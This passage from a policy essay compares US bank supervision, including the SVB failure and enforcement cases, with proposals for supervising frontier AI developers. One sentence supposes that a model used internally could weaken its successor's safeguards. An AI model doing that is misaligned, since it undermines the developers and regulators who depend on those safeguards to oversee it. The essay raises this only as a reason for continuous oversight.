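Kane recognised that this was only part of the explanation. Congress had also pressed supervisors to keep lenders open, and some supervisors may not have understood the danger until late. Tarullo adds that the theory doesn't distinguish agency heads, who know they will leave soon, from career examiners, who may never want a job in finance. The theory also explains less about banks that are not yet close to failing. An examiner who is lenient with such a bank may later appear in an inspector general's report, which gives the examiner a reason to be strict.

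Tarullo accepts that some examiners go easy on banks that might hire them, or come to think like bankers after years in the same building. Many people suspect that this explains the general pattern, but he doubts it. A bank has good reason to hire rigorous examiners instead of pliable ones. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, concluded that supervisors move to banks mainly because stricter enforcement makes their expertise valuable, and not as a reward for leniency.

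The Federal Reserve found no unethical behaviour by SVB's supervisors, though the finding is less reliable because the agency was reviewing itself. SVB's chief executive sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB. Reserve Bank directors may not take part in supervision, and the inspector general heard of no attempt to influence it, but was still concerned about how the arrangement looked. Fed officials considered removing the chief executive from the board once they were discussing a downgrade of SVB. They decided against it because the removal might have revealed confidential information about the bank's condition.

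### Would rules have done better?

Stricter rules would probably have helped. Under the rules the Fed relaxed in 2019, SVB would have had to meet the full liquidity coverage ratio, which requires enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of stress. The Fed estimates that SVB would have been about 9% short in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. The old rules would also have reduced its reported capital by $1.9 billion to reflect losses on bonds classed as available for sale, but they would not have counted the much larger losses on bonds classed as held to maturity. SVB might also have stayed smaller to avoid the requirements.

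SVB's main danger was its bond losses, which were well known to bank analysts without inside access and which a rule could have counted. Inside access let examiners see the failed stress tests and the model changes that made the bank's risk look smaller, which would be much harder to cover with a general rule.

Examiners' discretion produced some early warnings. They criticised SVB's liquidity planning in November 2021, eight months before the 30-day buffer became binding on the bank. But they also used their discretion to overlook two apparent violations of regulations: the missing buffer and the lack of a chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. They chose not to cite the vacancy because the bank was looking for a replacement. The record therefore supports discretion to investigate more than discretion to delay action.

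Congress tried to restrict the second kind of freedom after the savings and loan crisis. Under a system called prompt corrective action, an agency must take certain steps as a bank's capital falls through set levels, and may take others. This makes forbearance harder, but the levels depend on reported capital. SVB's reported capital looked healthy until shortly before it failed, so the system put no pressure on supervisors to act.

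## What legal limits bind bank supervisors, and have they held?

Courts can review a formal order against a bank, but supervisors work mostly through private findings that courts rarely see. Since 2024, bankers have argued that juries should hear the formal cases, and two federal appeals courts have rejected the argument. The best-known accusations of abuse concern informal pressure, where courts have intervened least.

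### Bringing a formal case

When the OCC serves a bank with a notice of charges, section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act (as reprinted by the Federal Reserve) requires the notice to state the facts and set a hearing 30 to 60 days later, unless the bank asks for a different date. A bank that fails to appear is legally treated as consenting to the order the OCC seeks, and a bank that consents cannot appeal.

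An administrative law judge, who is part of the executive branch, hears the witnesses and recommends a decision. Both sides can object in writing before the head of the agency decides the case and issues written findings of fact. A final order from the OCC takes effect 30 days after the bank is served. The bank has the same 30 days to petition a federal court of appeals, either the one for its home region or the D.C. Circuit. Filing a petition doesn't suspend the order unless the court says so.

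The court of appeals decides whether the agency broke the law, acted arbitrarily or lacked "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. It doesn't retry the case, so if reasonable people could disagree about the facts, the court sides with the agency.

A temporary order can last until the main case ends, but the bank has 10 days to ask a federal district court to suspend it. A bank or banker facing a fine has 20 days to request a hearing. If they don't, the fine becomes final and cannot be appealed.

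Cases move much more slowly than these deadlines suggest. Frank Bonan chaired a small Illinois bank that lent $1.25 million in December 2015 to a company that didn't yet legally exist. Two people who worked for Bonan owned the company, and their combined income was less than the annual loan payments. The FDIC brought charges in May 2021 and the hearing took place in January 2023. In December 2024, the FDIC's board banned Bonan from banking and fined him $105,000. The Seventh Circuit temporarily suspended the sanctions a few weeks later, as Jarvis reported in *7th Circ. Halts FDIC Enforcement Order Against Ex-Bank Chair* (2025). The court upheld them in August 2026 in *Bonan v. FDIC*, an opinion by Judge Scudder (2026).

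### The agency as prosecutor and judge

The agency that brings the charges also decides whether it has proved them, and Judge Wiener's opinion in *Ortega v. Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) shows that this can matter. Saul Ortega and David Rogers ran a Texas bank that needed capital after the 2008 crisis. The bank lent money to friends, relatives and staff, who used it to buy shares in the bank's parent company, which then passed some of the money back to the bank as new capital. The administrative law judge compared this to moving a $20 bill from one pocket to the other and claiming to be $20 richer. But she found that the OCC's lawyers had not proved enough to ban the two men from banking for it. The Comptroller disagreed and banned them, and the Fifth Circuit let the ban stand.

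The Supreme Court held in 1975 that an agency may investigate and judge the same case without necessarily violating due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, though critics see an obvious conflict of interest. A banker has to show actual bias. Bonan mainly argued that the FDIC's in-house judges inevitably favour the agency, which Scudder dismissed as speculation. Bonan also listed rulings that had gone against him, but adverse rulings alone are not evidence of bias. He complained too that he couldn't question most witnesses under oath before the hearing. The court saw no general right to do so, and noted that he could cross-examine them at the hearing.

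Bankers have also objected that the law protects the FDIC's in-house judges too strongly from removal by the president. The FDIC stopped defending those protections in February 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDIC Declines to Defend In-House Judges in Litigation With Bank* (2025). Bonan still lost on this point because he couldn't show that the protections had affected his case.

### Why private findings rarely reach a court

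A bank has no comparable way to challenge a matter requiring attention (MRA). Courts generally review only final agency action, roughly a decision that ends the agency's deliberations and has legal consequences. Since ignoring an MRA is not itself an unsafe practice, the agencies can argue that an MRA is not final action. A bank could ignore the MRA, wait for a cease-and-desist order and appeal that, but it would risk its rating and its merger plans in the meantime. If it signs a consent order instead, it loses the right to appeal.

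Critics say that MRAs and written guidance amount to rules that the agencies never put through notice and comment. As Tarullo notes, all three agencies adopted rules in 2021 confirming that guidance is not legally binding. The agencies could defend MRAs by arguing that a rule applies generally, while an MRA concerns the facts of one bank. That argument works for a single bank with an untested backup system, but much less well if examiners privately send the same demand to fifty banks, because the agency would then have a general requirement that it has never published. The banks could not easily prove this, since each would have to keep its own letter secret.

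The OCC and FDIC restricted MRAs in 2026 partly in response to this complaint, so a bank that appeals a finding internally can now cite a written standard. But the agencies imposed this limit on themselves and could remove it.

### Does "unsafe or unsound" give fair notice?

Due process also requires a law to give fair warning of what it prohibits, and "unsafe or unsound" gives very little. The usual defence is that supervisors provide the warning themselves. A cease-and-desist order mainly governs a bank's future conduct, and supervisors can impose a fine for an unsafe practice only if it was reckless or knowing.

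*Ortega* has evidence for both sides. The bank was recording interest on doubtful loans as income. In a 2009 memorandum of understanding, and again in consent orders in 2011 and 2012, the OCC told the bank to correct its accounting. The bank's chief auditor also raised the problem twice in 2012. These warnings make it hard for the bank's managers to claim that the OCC's penalties surprised them.

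The bank's sales of foreclosed property are a harder case. The OCC at first approved of selling these properties quickly. By 2011 it had noticed that the bank was lending the purchase price to buyers who had little ability to repay, and that many of the properties came back to the bank as a result. The OCC later treated these sales as misconduct too. I would not call this a trap, because the OCC had assumed the buyers could pay, but it shows how little a banker can rely on an examiner's encouragement. The two men did not make vagueness one of their six arguments on appeal.

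### Capital levels and judicial deference

Courts have left agencies almost complete freedom to decide how much capital a bank must hold, which is one of the most expensive things they can demand. After *Bellaire*, Congress let the agencies set whatever capital minimum they considered appropriate for a particular bank. In *FDIC v. Bank of Coushatta* (1991), the Fifth Circuit refused to review a capital directive issued under that law, because the capital level was left to the agency's discretion and judges had no legal standard for testing it. In *Frontier State Bank v. FDIC* (2012), the Tenth Circuit likewise declined to review the capital level that the FDIC had set for an Oklahoma bank, but it reviewed and upheld the rest of the order.

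For a bank with $2 billion of assets, raising the required ratio of capital to assets from 8% to 10% requires another $40 million of capital. The bank can contest the agency's claim that its lending is imprudent, but on these precedents it can't ask a court to decide whether 9% would have been enough.

*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) probably doesn't change this. For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. But it also recognised that Congress can give an agency discretion, in which case judges check that the agency stays within its limits and reasons properly. The capital law grants that discretion about as clearly as Congress could.

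"Unsafe or unsound practice" is a closer question. The statute lets an agency bring charges if "in the opinion of" the agency a bank is acting unsafely, which suggests discretion, but it doesn't expressly let the agency define the phrase. Scudder observed that Congress has often left the phrase undefined on purpose, to cover conduct that no other provision reaches. An agency could cite this as evidence of delegation, but a bank could reply that *Loper Bright* requires judges to find the best meaning of the words, whatever *Groos* said about agency expertise. Neither *Ortega* nor *Bonan* resolved the question, because the bankers made constitutional, procedural and evidentiary arguments instead. A court that did decide it might also reject the narrow 2026 definition, if it thought Congress had meant the Horne standard.

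### Jury trials after *Jarkesy*

The most serious recent threat to the formal process came from *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law", and the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore could not impose fines for securities fraud through its own judges. The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) describes a two-step test. A court first asks whether the claim is a kind that law courts traditionally heard, which it almost always is if the agency seeks a fine. The court then asks whether the case concerns "public rights", which Congress may assign to an agency without a jury.

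Fraud claims failed the second step because courts had been hearing them since before the country existed. But the Supreme Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let an agency impose fines for breaches of workplace-safety standards. Those standards resembled a detailed building code and had no counterpart in the common law, the law judges developed case by case.

Courts have so far applied *Atlas Roofing* to bank enforcement, but for different reasons. In *Ortega*, Wiener relied on history. National banks exist only because Congress created them, and Congress has always given their regulation to the executive branch. The SEC had long sued for fines in ordinary courts, but the banking agencies never had that option. In *Bonan*, Scudder asked whether anything like the FDIC's claims existed at common law around 1789. The phrase "unsafe or unsound" probably came from nineteenth-century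 state banking laws, so the claims easily passed this test.

The FDIC's claim that Bonan had also breached a fiduciary duty, the duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else, was much harder to decide. Courts of equity, which sat without juries, enforced such duties long before 1789. The Constitution gives federal courts power over cases in equity as well as law, so Scudder saw a good argument that these claims belong in court too. He found the question "a close and challenging call" but followed *Atlas Roofing* because the Supreme Court hasn't said otherwise.

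Duties on AI developers would have no obvious counterpart in 1789, which would help their supervisor under *Bonan*, but they would also lack the long history of exclusive executive enforcement that decided *Ortega* in the OCC's favor. Novelty may not be enough. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Fifth Circuit has since rejected the government's argument that vaping fines fell outside the common law because they belonged to a new and comprehensive scheme for tobacco products, and compared the fines to old claims against sellers of bad food and wine.

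A broad standard may make it particularly hard for an agency to enforce the law without going to court. In *Intuit v. FTC*, decided in March 2026, the Fifth Circuit held that the Federal Trade Commission had to go to court over deceptive advertising, even though it wanted only a cease-and-desist order and no fine. The court reasoned in part that a blanket ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices is nothing like a detailed building code. A ban on unsafe or unsound practices also lacks that kind of detail.

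The dispute continues in another banker's case, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page *Calcutt v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corp* (2026) lists as pending in the Sixth Circuit. The Chamber argued there in July for a jury whenever the FDIC seeks fines. The Supreme Court has also agreed to hear *Sun Valley*, a case about Labor Department penalties against a farm, and its decision may clarify what counts as a public right.

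If the banking agencies eventually lose, Congress will probably have to rewrite their statute, because it gives them no way to ask a court to impose a fine. The Federal Communications Commission's statute is one model. In 2026 the Supreme Court allowed that agency to issue orders to pay because the orders don't bind a company until the government proves its case to a jury. The banking agencies can't currently use this defence, because when they sue to collect an unpaid fine, section 8 forbids the court to consider whether the fine was valid.

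### No early exit

Bankers have also tried to stop cases before the agency finishes them. Section 8 says that, with listed exceptions, no court may "affect by injunction or otherwise" the issuance or enforcement of an order. In *Burgess v. Whang* (2025), Judge Wiener applied this bar even to claims that the proceeding itself was unconstitutional.

The FDIC began investigating Cornelius Burgess, a Texas bank's chief executive, in 2010. In 2017 it ordered a ban from banking and a $200,000 fine, but it had to start the case again because the Supreme Court ruled in another case that the SEC had appointed its in-house judges improperly. After a second judge recommended the same penalties, Burgess persuaded a district court to halt the case. The Fifth Circuit held that the district court had no power to do so, and in March 2026 the full court declined to reconsider (Orrick InfoBytes, *Fifth Circuit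 denies petition to review district court jurisdiction over FDIC enforcement*, 2026).

CBW Bank in Kansas met the same obstacle when it sued to stop an FDIC fine of about $20 million over its anti-money-laundering controls. A district court dismissed the bank's constitutional challenge, according to Orrick InfoBytes' *District court dismisses bank's constitutional challenge to FDIC administrative proceedings* (2025). The bank appealed and then settled in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDIC, Kansas Bank Reach Deal in Fight Over $20 Million Fine* (2026).

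The bar prevents banks from using lawsuits to delay urgent action. It also means that a banker with a sound constitutional objection may have to spend years in a proceeding that should never have taken place, because an appeals court will hear the objection only after the proceeding ends.

### Operation Choke Point

The Justice Department started Operation Choke Point in 2013 to investigate banks and payment companies that handled money for fraudulent merchants. Fraudsters need a bank to take money from their victims' accounts, so pressure on banks could stop many of them at once. Critics said the operation also cut lawful businesses off from banking. Their main evidence against bank supervisors was an FDIC list of merchant types associated with high risk, which included payday lenders and ammunition sellers alongside Ponzi schemes.

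The FDIC said that the list only gave examples and that banks could serve any lawful customer if they managed the risk. It withdrew the list in 2014. The following year its inspector general reported that the FDIC had played little part in the Justice Department's operation, and found no evidence that examiners had used the list to target banks. But a later report by the same office found that senior FDIC officials had pressed banks to stop making refund anticipation loans, which are short-term loans against an expected tax refund, even though the loans were legal.

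Payday lenders sued the agencies. A judge denied them a preliminary injunction in 2017, and the FDIC settled in 2019, acknowledging that some employees had acted inconsistently with its policies. The record therefore supports the claim that some officials pressured banks over lawful products, but it doesn't establish that bank supervisors ran a coordinated campaign against disfavoured industries.

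### Debanking and reputation risk

The argument returned over cryptocurrency. In 2022 and 2023 the FDIC sent private letters asking a number of banks to pause crypto-related activities or not to expand them. The letters became public through a lawsuit backed by Coinbase, a crypto exchange. The FDIC said crypto raised concerns about safety, consumer protection and financial stability, which was reasonable enough given the volatile market. But it restrained a lawful activity, one bank at a time, without publishing a rule. The letters mostly concern crypto services that banks wanted to offer, so they are weaker evidence for the more serious charge that supervisors made banks close crypto companies' accounts.

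Others allege that banks dropped customers over their politics or religion. In December 2025 the OCC published preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to some lawful industries. Those findings concern the banks' own policies. A bank might adopt such a policy because of supervisory pressure, fear of money-laundering penalties or its own dislike of the customer, and confidentiality makes it hard for an outsider to tell which.

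Much of the criticism focused on "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity will hurt a bank. Bad publicity can frighten depositors into leaving, but the concept also let examiners object to an unpopular customer without predicting any particular loss. The OCC removed it from its examinations in March 2025, and the Federal Reserve did the same in June. In August President Trump ordered regulators to remove it from their guidance, and in October the OCC and FDIC proposed a rule against using it. An examiner who wants a bank to drop a customer could still cite money laundering or fraud, so the change will only help if the agencies also check the evidence behind those concerns.

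### *NRA v. Vullo*

The clearest constitutional limit on this kind of pressure comes from a case about insurance. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers as well as banks. The department was investigating insurance policies endorsed by the National Rifle Association (NRA), some of which broke New York law. After a school shooting in Florida in February 2018, according to the NRA, Vullo told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that the department would overlook other violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. In April she published letters urging insurers and banks to consider the reputational risk of ties to the NRA.

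Vullo argued that the department was enforcing insurance law against illegal policies, and that officials are free to state their views. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously agreed that officials may do both, but held that they may not threaten a regulated company to punish or suppress someone else's speech. The NRA's allegations, if true, described such a threat.

The Court assumed the unproven allegations were true because it was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages anyway, because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. Lloyd's, which had allegedly received the threat, never sued. It settled with the department and stopped insuring the NRA's programmes.

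## What discretionary powers have researchers proposed for AI supervisors?

Researchers have proposed AI supervisors with strong powers since at least 2023. That year, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, called for safety standards, a requirement that developers register and report to the government, and an authority that could enforce the standards, perhaps through licences. *Certified Safe* (2024) argued for approval regulation, under which a developer, like a drug company, needs the regulator's certificate to pass set checkpoints, and the regulator can later order a recall. Peter Wills prefers a looser arrangement modelled on bank supervision, in which developers could generally go ahead, but officials would monitor them and could intervene.

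### Wills's proposal

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Wills begins by proposing that a legislature ban certain activities unless the developer submits to supervision. One example is training a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power.

The supervisor would receive regular reports on the developer's activities, safety measures and test results. Officials could then ask about a particular model, sit in on internal meetings, read documents and interview staff at any level, all without opening a formal investigation. They would learn about new capabilities before the public did, and could see how the developer was using its own AI tools.

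Supervisors could also act on what they learned. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to the model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence. Wills's full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), also proposes powers to prohibit or reverse a deployment.

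Suppose a developer reports that its new model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon. An official reads the test logs and sees that the testers stopped after two days, although they had spent three weeks on the previous model. If a rule required only that the developer test for this danger and publish the result, the developer would have complied. The supervisor Wills proposes could ask for another three weeks of testing, delay the release until it was done, and allow the release if the result held.

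Wills's summary doesn't say what the official would have to show before imposing that delay, and it has no equivalent of "unsafe or unsound practice". *Bellaire* suggests that a legislature should spell out both the power to delay a model and the grounds for using it.

### The argument from uncertainty

Wills argues that governments don't yet know which dangers from AI are real, and that many of the most serious are speculative. A strict rule written today might block useful work to prevent a harm that was never going to happen, and it might be out of date within months. Doing nothing, though, will leave governments unprepared if the danger proves real. Lawsuits are a poor remedy for harms to a whole society, such as the harm from a weapon that a model helped someone build. Supervision lets officials build expertise first and tighten their oversight when they see evidence of danger.

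Wills argues in the full paper that giving officials discretion carries risks, so supervision is justified only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the government's aim, supervision could achieve it, and the aim matters more than those risks. Wills concludes that supervision of frontier AI meets all three conditions.

The last condition looks the most doubtful, given how supervisors handled Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). An AI supervisor would have much less evidence to work with than they did. The uncertainty that makes rules hard to write also makes it hard to know when to stop a release. An official who waits for firm evidence may get it only after the harm has happened, but acting on suspicion will sometimes block a safe model. Wills therefore makes a stronger case for giving supervisors access to information than for giving them the power to intervene.

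### The dangers Wills lists

Wills accepts that supervisors may become too deferential to the companies they oversee, especially when those companies know more and pay far better. Bullock (2026), a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, notes that Meta has offered AI researchers ten-figure pay packages. Wills argues that government will still attract some talented people by offering them public service and real decisions to make.

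In the full paper, Wills borrows measures from bank and nuclear supervision to reduce capture. Supervisors would move to a different company at least every five years and wait several years before taking a job with one they had overseen. They would do more of their work away from company offices, and more reviews would compare one issue across several companies. Wills also suggests overlapping agencies, outside reviews of the supervisors, hiring people with varied views, and appointing a devil's advocate. Some of these measures have drawbacks. For example, a new team may be reluctant to overrule its predecessors, as happened at SVB.

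Another danger is that the supervisor will keep taking on duties until it neglects the gravest risks. Wills would limit supervision to the companies with the most capable models and let other regulators deal with the matters they handle better. Those limits would be hard to maintain after a scandal over, say, chatbots and children, unless another agency was clearly responsible for the issue.

Supervisors with access to a developer's secrets would also be a target for hackers and spies. Wills calls for strong security, but the summary does not describe it. Supervisors could sensibly inspect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, only at the developer's premises, so that there is no second copy to steal. This conflicts somewhat with moving supervisors off site to prevent capture.

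Wills offers less guidance on how to address arbitrary decisions, excessive zeal and companies' uncertainty about how to comply. According to the summary, these problems call for care in designing the system and choosing its staff, but any agency needs such care. Formal safeguards may not be enough either, since banks seldom use theirs to contest an examiner's demand.

### A team for each company

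A supervisor with Wills's powers could visit each developer once a year or assign a permanent team to each, an arrangement called dedicated continuous supervision. The Federal Reserve has permanent teams for the largest banks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants.

It suits AI partly because a developer may use a new model for its own research for months before selling it. During that time, the model could weaken its successor's safeguards, or someone could steal it. An inspection timed to the public release would come too late. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) similarly argues in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for federal oversight, that models in internal use can reach dangerous capability levels before the public has access to them.

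A permanent team is also harder to fool than a regulator that relies on reporting forms, because it can see things no form would cover. In ARI's fictional account of how its plan might work, examiners are at a developer called Unicorn AI every day, so they notice when a safety evaluation that used to take six weeks suddenly takes two, and they ask why.

Supervisors could pay constant attention to a developer without constantly inspecting it. Software could check routine data from the developer's own monitoring systems, and officials could meet regularly with staff. They would save deeper reviews for surprising results, which they might try to reproduce. To do so, they would want records of the model's outputs and written reasoning, and a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Not all supervisors would have to work in the developer's offices, since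 British bank supervisors mostly don't work in banks' offices.

Such teams are affordable only if there are few companies to watch. In 2014 the Fed had 15 to 20 people on each of its eight largest banking groups, or 120 to 160 in all. ARI's fictional developer is the twelfth to come under the law and gets a team of 10 to 12. Twelve such teams would need

12 × 10 = 120 to 12 × 12 = 144 examiners,

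about as many as the Fed used. The number of people is manageable, though finding 144 who understand frontier AI and will work for the government may not be. ARI's threshold for coverage is a training run of at least 10²⁶ operations and $100 million spent on training in the past year. More efficient training lets developers match frontier models with less computing power, so ARI wants the regulator to review the first figure regularly.

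Even a good supervisory team depends on what the company's staff record and hand over, and managers can always discuss things in person without leaving a record. A team that knows one developer well may also miss a danger common to all of them. After the 2007–09 crisis, bank supervisors addressed this same weakness with stress tests and reviews across several banks. ARI's scenario includes separate specialists who test every developer's models for one kind of risk, such as cyberattacks.

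Some people who distrust a central regulator also think the law should apply to companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. Companies are a more stable target for regulation than models. Dean Ball explains in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that developers update their models almost weekly, and that many legal thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which got much of their ability from later stages of training.

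### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin with broad principles, for example that developers reduce risks "to an acceptable level". Regulators would closely monitor each developer's compliance and have wide discretion to correct it. They might ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. As regulators gained experience and good practice emerged, they would replace many of the principles with specific rules.

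Some requirements should be more detailed than others. Schuett and colleagues think a regulator could already list the kinds of information a developer must report. To prevent misuse, however, they would have the regulator set a goal, such as how well a model's safeguards must withstand users' attempts to bypass them, and let developers choose the method. Methods change quickly, and a developer that must use a prescribed method has little reason to invent a better one.

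Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind this advice:

- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve them.
- Developers' interests differ from the public's.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a developer's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
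- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

They say more rules might be better if some of these are wrong. They also admit that the conflict of interest could support either approach, since a developer might exploit a vague principle or comply with a precise rule while defeating its purpose. Much of the argument depends on the claim that judging is easier than writing rules, and SVB's early liquidity grades are a reason to doubt that claim.

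American bank regulation moved roughly in the direction Schuett and colleagues recommend, from principles toward concrete rules, though it took decades. American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules from in-house experts and later became more principle-based.

Since 2024, developers and governments have done much that could support more specific rules. Three states now require safety frameworks, according to ARI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a plan for federal legislation. ARI wants a federal regulator to set minimum standards for the frameworks and update those standards using developers' commitments, government tests, outside research and examiners' findings. In the Unicorn scenario, a dispute over one company's cyber tests leads to a minimum testing method for all developers, who each have 60 days to revise their frameworks.

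ARI would let the regulator relax a technical standard if safety science improved, but never reduce the public's margin of safety. But nobody can measure that margin, so a regulator that wanted to drop a useless requirement might struggle to prove it was useless.

Government capacity has grown more slowly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models with developers' cooperation, but Bullock reports that its British counterpart has ten times its funding. The federal government has started to hold back models under other powers. Officials now exercise the discretion that researchers were debating in 2024, but they lack the expertise and the statute that Schuett and Wills wanted them to have.

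### Banking instruments and their AI counterparts

The main tools of bank supervision have rough equivalents in these proposals, but some of the resemblance is inferred.

| Banking instrument | AI counterpart | Proposed or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unsafe or unsound practices | General duty to keep the risks of frontier models acceptable | Schuett and colleagues propose the duty; the link to the banking phrase is inferred |
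| Capital requirement for one bank | Conditions for one developer, such as longer testing or tighter security | Wills proposes delays and changes to particular systems; standing conditions under regular review are inferred |
| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | Confidential findings letter with a deadline and a plan for repairs | ARI proposes it, in a fictional scenario |

The general duty would be broader than the banking standard it is modeled on. An examiner can compare a bank with "generally accepted standards of prudent operation", but Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2024 that best practices for testing dangerous capabilities did not yet exist. An AI supervisor would therefore have had to decide what prudence required as well as whether the developer had met that requirement.

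A supervisor could set conditions for individual developers. For example, if every developer had to allow 30 days for government testing before deploying a model, the supervisor could require 50 days from a developer whose own tests had twice underestimated its models' hacking ability. If another developer had good tests but poor security, the supervisor could let no more than 40 of its employees access its model weights. Like a capital add-on for weak governance, each condition would end when the developer had fixed the problem.

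The comparison with capital is flawed because a bank's capital absorbs a loss whatever caused it, including causes its supervisors never imagined, while 20 more days of cyber testing do nothing about a biological risk. Capital add-ons are also percentages of the same quantity, so the ECB can compare a 2% requirement with a 3% one. Nobody could say whether 20 days of testing was stricter than a 40-person limit, so favouritism would be harder to detect.

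The findings letter is the closest match. Unicorn tells the government 45 days before it intends to use a new model internally, and federal evaluators get 30 days to test it. Using better tools than the company's own testers have, they find that the model has crossed a hacking threshold in Unicorn's published framework. The examiner in charge sends a confidential letter to the chief safety officer, who has seven days to respond. Unicorn promises better tests, a new evaluation and extra safeguards. The matter takes a few weeks and never becomes public.

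A matter requiring attention (MRA) is based on an examiner's view of prudent banking or on a violation of law. This letter holds Unicorn to a threshold that Unicorn wrote itself under federal minimum standards, and Unicorn's framework already requires it to halt the deployment. ARI describes agency discretion as "bounded throughout". An emergency order to stop a developer would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

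Ordinary disputes may give officials more power than emergencies do. ARI says that if a safeguard's adequacy is disputed, the developer should halt further development or deployment until the dispute is resolved, but it sets no deadline for resolving it. An official who merely disagreed with a developer could therefore hold up a model for longer than 72 hours without going to court. ARI warns in its own scenario that a gate without a timetable is "an indefinite hold".

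### Objections to discretionary licensing

In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models to any foreign person, and Anthropic shut them down for everyone. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised this kind of official discretion in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse Than an "FDA For AI"* (2026). Londoño expects any system for vetting models to produce regulatory capture, political favouritism and legal uncertainty. Londoño argues that officials who can block a model can punish a company they dislike, and that they will be more tempted to do so when the product generates speech. Londoño thinks a formal approval process would also be a mistake, but would at least provide public reasons and a right of appeal.

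Ball had complained the month before, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The institute wants CAISI to keep evaluating models before release, but opposes requiring government permission to release them.

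These writers mostly object to improvised power. Londoño wants Congress to replace it with a statute, and Wills wants a statute too. But their complaint also applies to a confidential supervisor that decides case by case, because other developers could not learn from its decisions what it expected of them. Political bias would also be harder to prove than in banking. If an agency that oversees thousands of banks treats some of them unfairly, its decisions show a pattern, but an agency that oversees five or six developers can always say that each case is different.

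*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how model licensing could also be vulnerable in court under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. After *Vullo*, a developer could argue that an official delayed its model as punishment for the model's output, and a vague standard would make that accusation easier to believe.

### Private auditors, insurers and transparency

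Some critics would give much of the supervisor's work to private organisations. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, supports "regulatory markets", in which developers buy oversight from private regulators licensed by the government. Ball proposes a voluntary version, in which government-approved private bodies would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball believes a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and wants several private bodies to compete. He has since joined OpenAI, a company that any of these systems would cover, to build a frontier AI policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

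Competition could produce better tests or easier ones. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that an auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Ball's plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. ARI proposes paying auditors through a fund that the regulator runs, and never letting them judge whether a safety framework is good enough. Brundage et al. (2026) also favour independent audits, because outsiders can't reliably check leading developers' claims about their own safety. An audit can provide that check whether or not officials have the power to stop a model.

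The AI Frontiers essay prefers compulsory liability insurance, because insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a developer. The trouble is the size of the possible harm. Say a developer with $50 billion of assets faces a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is

1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion,

but the developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is

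1% × $50 billion = $0.5 billion.

Liability alone would give the developer a twentieth of the incentive it should have. Insurance adds the insurer's money, but no private insurer could cover the whole trillion. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes adding an industry fund for recurring losses and federal reinsurance for catastrophes. Like deposit insurance, federal reinsurance would weaken developers' incentive to be careful unless the government charged riskier developers more. To set the right premiums, officials would have to examine each developer's safety, which is much of a supervisor's job.

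Bullock and Christoph Winter's argument is harder for Wills to answer because it starts from the same uncertainty. *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments avoid overregulating now and build the ability to regulate well later. Bullock lists reporting requirements, transparency duties, whistleblower protection and better government hiring. These measures would provide much of the information Wills wants without giving officials a power they might misuse. Bullock concedes that libertarians may still see this as giving the government tools and trusting it not to invent reasons to use them.

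Wills could reply that legislatures are slow and that officials will need the power to act before Congress finishes debating it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, gives this reply some support. Rasser argues that the United States has no trusted, standard process for evaluating a model's security risks and no proportionate remedies, so officials turn to emergency export controls and private pressure. Bank supervisors had a similar gap in their powers before 1966.

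## Which discretionary powers do AI laws and bills contain?

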